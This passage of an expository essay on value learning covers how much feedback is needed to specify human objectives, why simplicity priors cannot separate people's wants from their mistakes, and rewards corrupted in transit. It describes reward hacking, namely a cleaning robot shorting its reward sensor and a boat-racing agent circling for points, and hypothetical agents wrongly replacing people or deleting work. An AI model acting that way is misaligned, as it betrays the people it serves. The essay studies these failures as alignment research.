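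$$0.9\times 0.85-0.1\times 2.32\approx 0.53\text{ bits.}$$

Specifying a million-bit objective would then take about 1.9 million comparisons. The table applies the same rate to the other estimates, assuming a person answers one question a minute for 2,000 hours a year.

| Estimate | Bits | Ideal comparisons | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vergara-Browne and colleagues, school mathematics given a language model | 4,358 | 8,200 | 140 hours |
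| A million-bit objective | 1 million | 1.9 million | 16 years |
| *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, low estimate | 800 million | 1.5 billion | 13,000 years |
| Asimov Press, one person's compressed DNA | 4.6 billion | 8.7 billion | 72,000 years |
| *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, high estimate | 8 trillion | 15 trillion | 126 million years |

Real comparisons carry less information than this. If the agent is already 95% sure which outcome the person prefers, the answer is worth only about 0.12 bits on average, less than a quarter of the ideal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, makes a similar point about the method companies use to train language models on human judgements. A comparison is informative when the two options differ a lot in the features that matter and the answer is still uncertain. Annotators also differ in reliability,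 so it matters who is asked.

Other kinds of feedback can carry more information. Someone who picks one instruction out of a million conveys up to 20 bits, as much as 38 ideal comparisons with 10% errors. An instruction such as "Never wake me unless there is an emergency" settles thousands of comparisons at once. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) defines a measure of how much feedback reduces uncertainty about the reward, and proves that an agent can learn efficiently from language when each piece of feedback is informative enough. A demonstration with 100 steps and ten possible actions per step could in principle carry 332 bits, but it usually carries less because most steps follow from a few earlier choices. Richer feedback reduces the number of answers the agent needs but not the number of bits, and the agent has to interpret the sentence or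 demonstration correctly.

### Published estimates and theorems

*The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that developers collect 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons from fairly similar annotators, and would need 10 million to 100 million to represent people worldwide. These rough figures reflect differences between people as well as the complexity of any one person's values. Even the higher estimate is far fewer comparisons than the genome figure would require.

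*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* estimates how many demonstrations are needed with a formula by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for rewards that are a weighted sum of $k$ features. With a horizon of about 100 steps, the formula gives 20 billion demonstrations for 1,000 features and about 100 million for 10. The post concludes that complex values might be impossible to learn. But the formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, not the minimum, so it cannot show that learning is impossible. The post also argues that evolution forced human motivation through a few simple channels. Its commenters reply that a simple reward signal can train complicated values, because the brain also learns from a lifetime of complicated experience.

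At the other extreme, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that comparisons of $p+1$ well-chosen trajectories can be enough if the reward is a weighted sum of $p$ known features. Each comparison also records how strongly the person prefers one trajectory, so it carries far more than one bit. In practice, nobody knows whether the reward has this form or which trajectories to pick, and according to the paper, many more comparisons will probably be needed.

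A broad prior drops the assumption that makes such small numbers possible. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) reduces learning an unknown reward to learning which of two options is better. In its hard case, the preferences are independent, so the answer to one comparison gives no information about the others. The computable utility functions include every finite pattern of independent preferences, so no fixed number of comparisons is enough for all of them.

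A simplicity prior can still give a guarantee that depends on the length of the true function. Suppose the agent sees $n$ random, error-free comparisons and picks any program of up to a million bits that fits them all. There are about $2^{1{,}000{,}001}$ programs of that length or shorter. A program that gets 1% of comparisons wrong has a $0.99^n$ chance of fitting all $n$, so after about 69 million comparisons it is unlikely that any such program still fits. This is much more than the 1.9 million needed in the ideal case, but the number grows only in proportion to the program's length. The guarantee covers only new comparisons drawn at random from the same source.

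The choice of comparisons also matters. An error bound in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) depends on the complexity of the set of reward functions, the size of the true gaps between options, and how well the comparisons connect the options. Halving the gap the agent has to detect quadruples the error term. Connection matters because an agent that compares drinks only with drinks and medicines only with medicines never learns how a drink ranks against a medicine. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) studies how the gaps and connections change when one option in each pair is the best of several samples.

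Two recent papers argue for much stricter limits. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about the true reward $r^*$ must go into the reward $\hat r$ that a very capable agent maximises, if the result is to be safe. Their bound is

$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r)\ge\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\;d_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

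The left side is the number of bits that $\hat r$ contains about $r^*$, and the designer's message must be at least that long. $V^\dagger$ is the lowest average reward that counts as safe. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and spread of the true reward when the agent maximises an unrelated function. $d_{\text{KL}}$ measures how different two biased coins are, where one lands heads with probability $V^\dagger$ and the other with probability $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$. $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest chance, averaged over the environments the agent might be in, that the agent could bring about any particular outcome. If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5 and $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ is 0.001, $d_{\text{KL}}$ is about 4 bits. If $p_{\text{att}}$ is one in a million, $\hat r$ must then contain at least 4 million bits about $r^*$. Most outcomes turn out to be unattainable, so the designer has to specify a long list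 of safe ones to include one that the agent can reach.

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about another. No finite program could describe infinitely many independent rewards. If a finite program can describe human values, sending that program is enough, however small $p_{\text{att}}$ is. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes form groups with the same reward. They argue that grouping helps little if the outcomes in a group are equally attainable, since a group is then no easier to reach than a single outcome. But an agent could reach a broad group such as "everyone is alive and well" in many ways. If it could do so in half of all environments, the bound in the example would fall to 8 bits. The result is a reason to worry if human values don't generalise, but it doesn't establish whether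 they do.

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) treats the person as a channel with limited capacity. Values become judgements, then feedback, and each step can lose information. If there are $M$ equally likely possibilities and the feedback carries at most $C$ bits about them, the agent picks the wrong one with probability at least $1-(C+1)/\log_2 M$. With about a million possibilities and 4 bits, that minimum is 75%. Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot overcome this limit. This is true if the capacity covers all the feedback the agent will ever get about the target. But if a person's values stay the same and each new question draws out new information, the total grows with the number of questions. The limit then applies only to values that people cannot express in any answer.

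### Cases that nobody has rated

Even a very large number of comparisons can fail to distinguish between two utility functions. Suppose two functions agree on every case that people have rated, and one is 20 bits shorter. The prior favours the shorter function by $2^{20}$ to one, or about a million to one. More ratings of the same kind would not change those odds, as with the drinks robot that had seen only daytime requests.

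In one of Arbital's examples, an AI understands everything about a good life except that someone has to be conscious to experience it. If every rated case involves real people, a function that includes this requirement fits the ratings no better than a shorter one that omits it.

If the requirement takes 20 bits to write down, the agent gives the longer utility function, which includes it, a probability of only about 0.000001. Suppose that utilities run from 0 to 1, and that a plan to replace people with unconscious copies gains 0.00001 under the shorter function and loses 1 under the longer one. The expected gain is about 0.00001 and the expected loss is about 0.000001, so the agent goes ahead.

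Removing the preference for short functions would not solve this. For every 20-bit exception that people care about, there are about a million that they don't, such as "unless it is the third Tuesday in March". The weights have to add up to 1, so the prior cannot give substantial weight to all of them. A simplicity prior correctly gives most of them little weight, but it also gives little weight to the important ones because they take just as many bits to specify.

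How much this matters depends on how fragile human values are. Arbital suggests that an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* replies that in fields such as medicine or parenting the essentials are a small part of the whole, and most errors in the rest do limited harm. That is plausible for errors scattered at random, but the errors of a simplicity prior fall on whatever the rated cases had in common. Muehlhauser and Helm retell a perhaps apocryphal story in which an army trained a neural network to spot tanks in photos. The network learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones instead, because all the photos with tanks were taken on one sunny day and all those without on one cloudy day. More photos from the same two days would not have helped.

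### Choosing better questions

An agent can save a lot of feedback by choosing its questions carefully, for example by asking about the cases where its hypotheses disagree. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares choosing pairs of options at random with choosing them as a sorting algorithm would. For 1,000 options, seeing every pair at least once would take about 6.8 million random comparisons, while sorting takes about 10,000. Sorting relies on preferences being consistent, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) also suggests choosing the most informative pairs to keep the work feasible for human experts.

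A well-chosen question also quickly overcomes the longer function's 20-bit handicap, which amounts to prior odds of about a million to one against it. One such question is whether a world of unconscious copies would be as good as one of real people. With a 10% error rate, each "no" favours the longer function by 9 to 1, so seven independent people who all say no would put it ahead by more than 4 to 1.

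However, the agent has little reason to ask it, because it is already almost certain of the answer. Even a perfectly reliable reply would provide only about 0.00002 bits of information on average, so a method that picks the most informative question would rank this one near the bottom. Weighing the stakes doesn't help much either. A one-in-a-million chance of avoiding a loss of 1 is worth 0.000001, so the agent won't ask if the person's time and annoyance amount to a loss of 0.00001.

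Designers could make the agent ask whenever any two functions disagree, whatever their weights. But under a universal prior, some functions disagree about almost everything. There are about a million possible 20-bit exceptions, and if each needed its own question, one person would take around nine years to answer them all, or about 9,000 years for 30-bit exceptions. Open questions such as "What would be wrong with this plan?" are much more efficient because people can name only the exceptions that matter. But people have to think of an exception to name it, and they may not foresee a problem with a technology that doesn't exist yet.

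Good questions can therefore break many ties between hypotheses, especially if the agent already has a good model of people and can ask in ordinary language. But a question can only separate hypotheses that predict different answers, and preferences and mistakes can predict the same answers, as in the example of the coffee drinker on dark mornings.

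## Can a simplicity prior separate what people want from the mistakes they make?

An agent with a very broad prior and a fixed observation model can mistake a person's error for a preference, as it did with the coffee drinker on dark mornings. Systematic human biases, such as procrastination, can mislead it in the same way.

### When a habit looks like a preference

In a 2017 essay on inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward function from behaviour), Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. She waits until the last day. A rational person would do the work on the first day or not at all, since it is equally unpleasant on any day and finishing early is slightly better. An algorithm that observes Alice is given how unpleasant the work is and infers how much she values finishing. Its model of her includes random mistakes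 but not procrastination. After six days of waiting, it assigns a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the effort. When she does the work on the ninth day, it attributes all her behaviour to noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started.

That agent could adjust only the value of finishing and the amount of noise. A universal prior also contains a utility function under which finishing on the last day is best. Suppose the agent uses the drinks robot's observation model, in which people do what they prefer 90% of the time. If Alice wants to finish as soon as possible, each of her eight days of waiting is a mistake, and the record has a probability of $0.1^8\times 0.9$. If she wants to finish on the last day, she made no mistakes, and the probability is $0.9^9$. The evidence favours the second hypothesis by $9^8$, or about 43 million to 1, enough to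 outweigh the prior penalty for a clause of 25 bits. Evidence from two papers would outweigh the penalty for a clause of 50 bits. The agent with the narrow prior ended up not knowing what Alice wanted, whereas this one becomes confident in the wrong answer. If it manages her calendar, it will fill the first eight days with other things.

Long plans cause a similar problem. In another example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on the hundredth. The hypothesis that they enjoy boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A hypothesis with the right goal but a slightly wrong schedule might get two days wrong, and the 90% model would favor the first hypothesis over it by 9 to 1.

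Adding the right bias to the observation model helps. In the Alice example, a second agent allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards, and it never became confident that she didn't care about the task. But adding the wrong bias can mislead the agent. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month ahead and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An agent that allows only for hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

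A bias that the agent knows about can even make inference easier. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whatever the nearby rewards are worth, so their path reveals nothing about those rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so their path shows which reward is larger.

The observation model may have to be very accurate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that the standard models are robust to some kinds of error but not others. Even a mild error in the assumed discount rate, or in the assumed effects of a person's actions, can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. Inverse reinforcement learning can still work well in narrow tasks such as route choice, where people probably act more sensibly than they do when scheduling tedious work.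 Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that Google Maps learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its routes by 16–24%.

### Learning the planner as well

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so an obvious next step is for the agent to learn the observation model together with the objective. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows a basic problem with this approach.

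Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair $(p,R)$. $R$ is the person's reward function, and $p$ is their planner, which maps a reward function to behaviour and includes all their biases and mistakes. The behaviour is a policy $\pi$, a rule that gives the person's action in every situation, so $p(R)=\pi$. The agent has to infer $p$ and $R$ from $\pi$. They assume that the agent already knows $\pi$ perfectly, even for situations that never arise, so more observations of behaviour can't help it.

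The paper's first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy $\pi$. The proof pairs any reward function $R$ with a planner that ignores its input and always outputs $\pi$. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function, and whatever the agent does, its regret could be at least half of the largest possible regret. The paper compares this to David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts alone.

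A preference for simple hypotheses usually gets round theorems of this kind. A planner that ignores its input looks contrived, so a simplicity prior might be expected to penalise it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't, using three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy:

- The indifferent planner $p_\pi$ outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward function is. Its partner is a reward of zero for everything.
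- The greedy planner $p_g$ takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Its partner is $R_\pi$, which gives 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for anything else.
- The anti-greedy planner $-p_g$ takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Its partner is $-R_\pi$.

A fourth way to get things wrong is to negate both the planner and the reward function. For any planner $p$, the negated planner $-p$ acts on a reward function $R$ as $p$ would act on $-R$. Two negations cancel, so if $(p,R)$ fits the policy, $(-p,-R)$ fits it too.

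For example, suppose someone wants to go to the gym every day, but rain puts them off. They go on dry days and stay at home on wet ones. Five pairs explain this equally well:

| Planner | Reward function | What an agent would do to maximise the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible: pursues the reward, but rain puts the person off | 1 for each gym visit | Help the person get there in the rain |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular |
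| Greedy | 1 for the gym when dry and for home when wet | Keep the routine as it is |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for the gym when dry and for home when wet | Keep the person at home when dry and send them out when wet |
| Sensible planner, negated | −1 for each gym visit | Keep the person at home every day |

All five predict the person's behaviour perfectly, so only the prior can separate them.

### Why the degenerate pairs are short

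Running a planner on its reward function produces the policy. A program for any pair that fits $\pi$ therefore becomes a program for $\pi$ with a few extra instructions:

$$K(\pi)\le K(p,R)+c_1$$

It also takes only a few instructions to turn a program for $\pi$ into a degenerate pair. For the indifferent planner, they are "ignore the input and run this policy". For $R_\pi$, they are "return 1 if the action matches the policy, otherwise 0", and the greedy planner is a short loop that finds the highest-scoring action. This gives

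$$K(\text{degenerate pair})\le K(\pi)+c_2\le K(p,R)+c_1+c_2$$

The inequality holds for every pair that fits the policy, so even the shortest is at most $c_1+c_2$ bits shorter than a degenerate one.

The constants depend on the programming language, and someone could contrive a language in which the sensible pair is written with a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language "c-reasonable" if converting a pair into any of the degenerate pairs, or into its own negation, adds at most $c$ bits. In such a language, all three degenerate pairs are within $c$ bits of the shortest pair that fits the policy (their Proposition 7), and $(p,R)$ and $(-p,-R)$ are within $c$ bits of each other (Proposition 8).

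A planner-reward pair and its negation may have nearly the same program length. Replacing "highest" with "lowest" in a planner, and swapping the plus and minus signs in a reward function, need not make either program longer. Any difference of a few bits would come from the choice of programming language, not from which pair is right. With equal weights, $R$ and $-R$ cancel exactly in the agent's expected utility, and so do $R_\pi$ and $-R_\pi$. If the weights were only nearly equal, the agent's choices would depend on small, arbitrary differences in program length.

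### How long is the sensible pair?

These propositions don't show that the agent will favour a degenerate pair over the sensible one. If the sensible pair were 30 bits shorter than the degenerate ones, the prior would favour it by about a billion to one, and Proposition 7 would still hold with $c=30$. The pessimistic conclusion also requires the sensible pair to be much longer than the shortest one. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture and give mostly qualitative arguments for it.

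One argument is that human biases are complicated. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A description of a sensible planner would have to include how strong this effect is for each person and product, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. That takes a lot of information, but a full description of the person's behaviour already includes much of it.

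The stronger argument is that specifying the sensible pair takes information that the behaviour does not contain. People disagree about what counts as a mistake. Researchers found that Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. Participants in another study disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also change how people assess their own values. Separating wants from mistakes therefore means settling many questions that the policy leaves open. If this takes 100 extra bits, a simplicity prior gives the sensible pair about $10^{30}$ times less weight than a pair that does not need them.

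The paper's last argument is that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for separating what people want from the mistakes they make. Their failure is weak evidence about the shortest program, since nobody can search through all short programs.

One argument against the conjecture is that brains may compute actions from something like values. If so, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might have the same structure, and the sensible pair would need only a few more bits to mark which part of the program is the reward function. The sensible pair would then be about as simple as the degenerate pairs, or slightly simpler. But even if the conjecture is false, a simplicity prior wouldn't separate the reward function from its negative.

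Changing the measure of simplicity does not help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the indifferent pair stays near the minimum even if the measure also penalizes long running times, because the pair runs about as fast as the policy. The greedy pair is slower because it must check every action, but a planner that can read the reward function's code can skip the checks. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes the three degenerate pairs, but a program can get around the requirement by using one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest.

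### An experiment with simulated people

Shah and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn people's biases in practice. They simulated people walking through 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Some planned optimally. Others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to hyperbolic discounting, and each type also had a noisy version, for twelve in all. The agent used a neural network as its model of the planner and saw 8,000 examples of behaviour. Shah and colleagues then had the agent plan with the rewards it had inferred, and measured how much of the available true reward it earned. They also tested how well it predicted people's moves after the walls changed.

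| How the agent modelled the person | Share of possible reward earned, average | Moves predicted correctly, optimal person |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed they were optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assumed they were noisily rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 63.6% |
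| Learned planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The agent without a starting assumption predicted best for all twelve types of people, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. The theorem gives reason to expect this result, although the experiment used an ordinary neural network rather than a universal prior. The result is also a reason for caution about the dominance bound, which guarantees good predictions but not accurate rewards.

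The two methods that learned biases successfully were both given extra information. One had the true rewards for 7,000 of the examples, and the other was first trained to imitate 7,000 simulated optimal people. Both also assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. That assumption isn't enough by itself to separate rewards from biases, because someone who always maximises their reward behaves exactly like someone who always minimises its negative.

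Learning the planner also lowered the reward earned. When the simulated person was optimal, exact planning earned 98.1% of the possible reward, while the network that learned from known rewards earned 86.9%. Shah and colleagues conclude that agents will need some middle ground between learning biases from data and building in known ones.

### What is still ambiguous when the planner is known

Even an agent that knows the planner may be unable to identify the reward function. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons. The first, which they call representational, is harmless, because adding a constant to every reward or multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes what an optimal person does. The second, which is experimental, is that the agent hasn't seen the person in situations that would distinguish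 the possible reward functions. In one of their mazes, someone always takes the shortest path to square x, which passes through square y. They may value only x, or they may also value y a little. If new walls put x at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the person goes to y, then they value y.

An experimenter who can arrange any environment can remove the experimental ambiguity quickly. In Amin and Singh's method, the experimenter first finds the best and worst states by offering the person choices between pairs of states. For every other state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the person is indifferent. Because many states can be tested in the same environment, about 30 environments are enough for a thousand states at a precision of one part in a thousand. But the method requires the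 person to choose optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as a third kind of ambiguity, which arises when the person makes mistakes and may remain even with more environments.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what unlimited data would leave undetermined about the reward function for several known planners. If a person is noisily rational, their behaviour can't reveal two kinds of change to the reward function. One adds bonuses that later penalties always cancel, such as a bonus for entering the kitchen that is cancelled by the time the person leaves. The other changes the rewards for an action's possible results while keeping their average the same.

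Suppose a vending machine's only button gives coffee or tea with equal probability. A person who values coffee at 1 and tea at 0 gets an average of 0.5 per press, and so does a person with the opposite tastes, so they will use the button identically. If an engineer then repairs the machine so that it always gives coffee, the first person gets 1 per press and the second gets 0. Such differences in reward don't matter if the agent only has to find the best policy in the environment where it learned. However, the paper proves that wherever an action's effects change, a reward function that fitted the old data perfectly can give that action any value. A universal prior would favor the shortest reward function that fits the old data.

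Comparisons can reveal more about a person's reward than behaviour can. If the agent can ask the person to compare any possible stretches of events, including a single cup of coffee and a single cup of tea, noisy answers determine the reward for everything that can happen. Skalse and colleagues point out that noisy answers can reveal more than perfect ones. Someone who always picks the better option reveals only how they rank the options, but if they sometimes pick the worse one, an agent with the right noise model can also infer the size of the difference from how often they do so. If the noise model is wrong, the agent infers the wrong size, as in the example of the steady person who picked left 80 times out of 100.

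Economists face the same problem with beliefs, which also affect choices and can't be observed directly. Rawat and Rust explain that choices alone don't identify both preferences and beliefs without further assumptions, though treating the preferences as known can help identify the beliefs. The successful method in the grid experiment similarly learned the planner from tasks with known rewards.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, describe an observer who sees only someone's choices among slot machines. Suppose the person fails to notice half of their wins. Machines that pay out 80% and 40% of the time seem to them to pay out 40% and 20% of the time. The paper proves that, however long the observer watches, this person's choices follow exactly the same probabilities as those of an unbiased person whose machines actually pay out 40% and 20% of the time.

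An observer who can intervene is better able to detect confirmation bias, in which people dismiss results that contradict what they believe. The observer makes a machine pay nothing for many plays in a row. An unbiased person loses faith in it and moves to another, while someone with confirmation bias who already trusted the machine is likely to keep playing. The test doesn't work on the person who misses half their wins, because a run of losses looks the same to them as to anyone else. It also depends on having only two candidate planners. A universal prior contains many more, including some that would respond to the losses in the same way for different reasons. The policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already includes the person's response to every such test.

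### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people want, or what counts as a mistake, that nobody can derive from behaviour alone. They point out that people routinely judge one another's wants and mistakes, and that these judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. An agent could build such assumptions into its prior as an extra factor $w$:

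$$P(p,R)\;\propto\;2^{-K(p,R)}\,w(p,R)$$

This factor must be large enough to outweigh the difference in program length. If the sensible pair is 100 bits longer than a degenerate one, a rule that favours it by a thousand to one offsets only 10 of those bits.

A normative assumption also has to favour the right pairs of planner and reward. The most familiar one is that people are close to rational. This counts heavily against the anti-greedy planner and against the negative of the true reward, since both describe someone who is extremely bad at getting what they want. But it doesn't count against the greedy pair, because a person who is rewarded for exactly what they do is perfectly rational. In the gym example, near-rationality would favour the conclusion that the person likes staying in when it rains, which is the mistake the agent made about Alice.

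Ruling out the greedy pair therefore also requires an assumption about rewards. Shah and colleagues allowed rewards to depend on which square a person was in but not on which action they took, so their agent could not directly represent "a reward for whatever the person does". This restriction probably helped their methods work, but it also narrowed the set of objectives, and it would be wrong for people who care about how they do something as well as the result. A broad prior avoids such restrictions, but it needs another way to distinguish what people want from what they do out of habit.

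Recent work makes these assumptions more detailed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers preferences from someone who is still learning what to do, whereas earlier methods assumed a person's way of acting stays the same. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts how rational the agent assumes people to be when they give feedback on a language model. It argues that the adjustment should depend on the particular answer, because distrusting every answer to a misleading question also discards those from people who were not misled. Both papers replace a crude planner with a better one, but someone still has to decide what counts as a bias.

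### Looking at how the brain decides

Two people can behave identically for different reasons, and an observer might be able to tell those reasons apart by examining their brains. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. Only one unlikely pair of cards can beat her hand, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. The call fits both aims, even though they are opposites in this game. An observer who could see whether she based her decision on the cards or on Bob's manner could tell which aim she had.

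In Bayesian terms, this evidence changes the likelihood, not the prior. A pair now has to match both the behaviour and the steps that led to it. The indifferent planner would fit badly if recordings clearly showed a brain weighing outcomes before acting. For the same reason, recordings might help with a case raised by Steinhardt and Evans, in which a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex. Whether the reflex is evidence of the pilot's values depends on mental processes that an agent can't see in a video.

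But the agent would have to know what the activity means. The poker example is easy because the variables in both versions of Alice's program have names like "probability of winning", but neurons have no such labels. Suppose a signal in the brain rises whenever a person is about to approach something. An agent could interpret it as a reward that the person maximises or as a penalty that they perversely seek out. Choosing the first interpretation is a normative assumption, although a much smaller and less controversial one than a full theory of human bias.

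### Asking people what they want

Asking the gym-goer what they wanted doesn't settle the matter, because speaking is also behaviour. The full policy already includes everything the person would say in answer to any question, and the degenerate pairs fit those answers too. If the person says, "I wish I'd gone, but the rain put me off," then under the greedy pair they said it because they were rewarded for saying it.

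Statements become evidence once the agent assumes that people usually mean what they say. If it assumes that they are right about their own wants 90% of the time, each independent statement favours the sensible pair over a pair that predicts the opposite answer by 9 to 1, or about 3.2 bits. Overcoming a 100-bit handicap would take 32 such statements, far fewer than the millions of comparisons the agent might need to learn the details of someone's values. The assumption also determines the sign of the reward function.

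The 32 statements have to be independent, though, and people's errors about themselves often aren't. Someone who believes they love the gym, but only likes the idea of loving it, will give the same wrong answer 32 times. The answers may also change with the order of the questions, and the men in the photo experiment gave reasons for choices they had never made. Stated preferences are therefore most useful alongside behaviour, for example when a person repeatedly says they want to exercise and also buys a better raincoat. The agent still has to assume that the person is honest, which it can't check from behaviour alone, and that nobody, including the agent, has influenced what the person says.

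## What can a broad prior learn when the feedback itself may be corrupted?

An agent receives feedback through physical systems such as cameras, microphones and computer programs, and any of these can fail. A cleaning robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the highest possible reading. The robot's evidence is then false, even though nobody lied to it or was mistaken about what they wanted.

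Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model such cases as a "corrupt reward Markov decision process". The agent moves between a finite number of states by taking actions. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, which measures what the designers want, and a corruption function $C_s$, which turns the true reward into the one the agent observes:

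$$\hat R(s)=C_s(\dot R(s))$$

Where the sensor works, $C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged. In the shower, it returns 1 whatever the true reward is. The model also covers badly written rewards. In one boat-racing game, an agent lost every race but got a high score by circling a small lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets. The observed reward on that loop was high, but the true reward was zero.

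Corruption is harder to deal with than random noise, because noise averages out if the agent visits a state many times, but a corrupted state gives the same false reading on every visit.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

If any corruption is possible, no agent can be sure of doing well. Everitt and colleagues prove this by pairing each possible world with an opposite one. Take any world with true reward $R$ and corruption $C$. In the opposite world, the true reward is $R^-(s)=1-R(s)$ and the corruption is $C^-_s(x)=C_s(1-x)$. The observed reward in the opposite world is then

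$$C^-_s(R^-(s))=C_s\big(1-(1-R(s))\big)=C_s(R(s))$$

which is the observed reward in the first world. The agent has the same experiences in both worlds, so it acts the same way in both. But its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, and to $t$ over $t$ steps.

Let $M$ and $m$ be the most and the least true reward that any policy could earn in the first world. The most that any policy could earn in the opposite world is $t-m$. An agent that earns $G$ in the first world earns $t-G$ in the other, so its regrets are

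$$M-G\qquad\text{and}\qquad (t-m)-(t-G)=G-m$$

These add up to $M-m$, the regret of the worst possible policy in the first world, so one of them is at least half of $M-m$. Applying this to the world where $M-m$ is largest gives the theorem that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest worst-case regret any policy could have.

Suppose the robot's sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. A robot that spends 70% of its time in the shower loses 0.3 per step if the readings are right and 0.7 if they are reversed. If it splits its time evenly, it loses 0.5 per step either way. More exploration doesn't help, because the readings will never change. Armstrong and Mindermann's bound for irrational people is also one half, and opposite reward functions fit the same data there too.

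The theorem applies to every policy, including that of an agent with a universal prior. Such an agent would still favor one of the two worlds, because "the sensor works" is probably shorter to write than "the sensor shows one minus the truth". If the difference is 10 bits, the agent trusts its sensor by about 1,000 to 1. That is a sensible default, since most sensors work most of the time. But the odds come entirely from the prior, and no sensor reading can change them.

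### Two corrupt states are enough

Everitt and colleagues next add assumptions that should make the problem easier. The designers may know of some safe states, such as the laboratory, where the sensor certainly works. At most $q$ of the other, "risky" states are corrupt. The agent can reach every state and stay there for any length of time. High rewards are also common. At least half of the risky states have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least 90% have a true reward of 0.1 or more, and so on.

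"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" analyses two Bayesian agents whose priors have full support, so they give some weight to every world in the class. One agent maximises the reward it expects to observe. The other, like a value learner, treats the observed reward only as evidence and maximises the expected true reward. Theorem 16 shows that with $n$ risky states, of which two or more may be corrupt, there are classes of worlds in which both agents can lose $1-1/n$ per step in the long run. With ten risky states, the loss is 0.9 out of a maximum possible reward of 1 per step.

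An example with ten states, whose sensor readings are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, illustrates the proof. After visiting them all, the value learner settles in the state that looks best, presumably the one that reads 1.0. In one of the worlds it considers possible, the sensor has swapped the readings of the best and worst states, so the state that reads 1.0 is really worth 0.1. Only two states are corrupt in that world, and high rewards are as common as before. The value learner sees the same readings there, so it settles in the same state and earns 0.1 per step forever. A different prior might make it settle in another state, but for every state it could choose, there is a world in which that state is worth 0.1.

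For the value learner, the theorem requires a prior under which, in at least one world, a single state has a strictly higher expected true reward than all the others once the agent has seen every state. Only some very evenly balanced priors fail this condition, and a universal prior would almost certainly meet it. A broader prior doesn't help, because the swapped world predicts the same readings as the world where the sensor works.

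However, average regret can be much lower than worst-case regret. If the agent gives the swapped world a probability of 1% and otherwise trusts its readings, it expects to lose only 0.009 per step to that possibility, and its choice is the best available given its beliefs.

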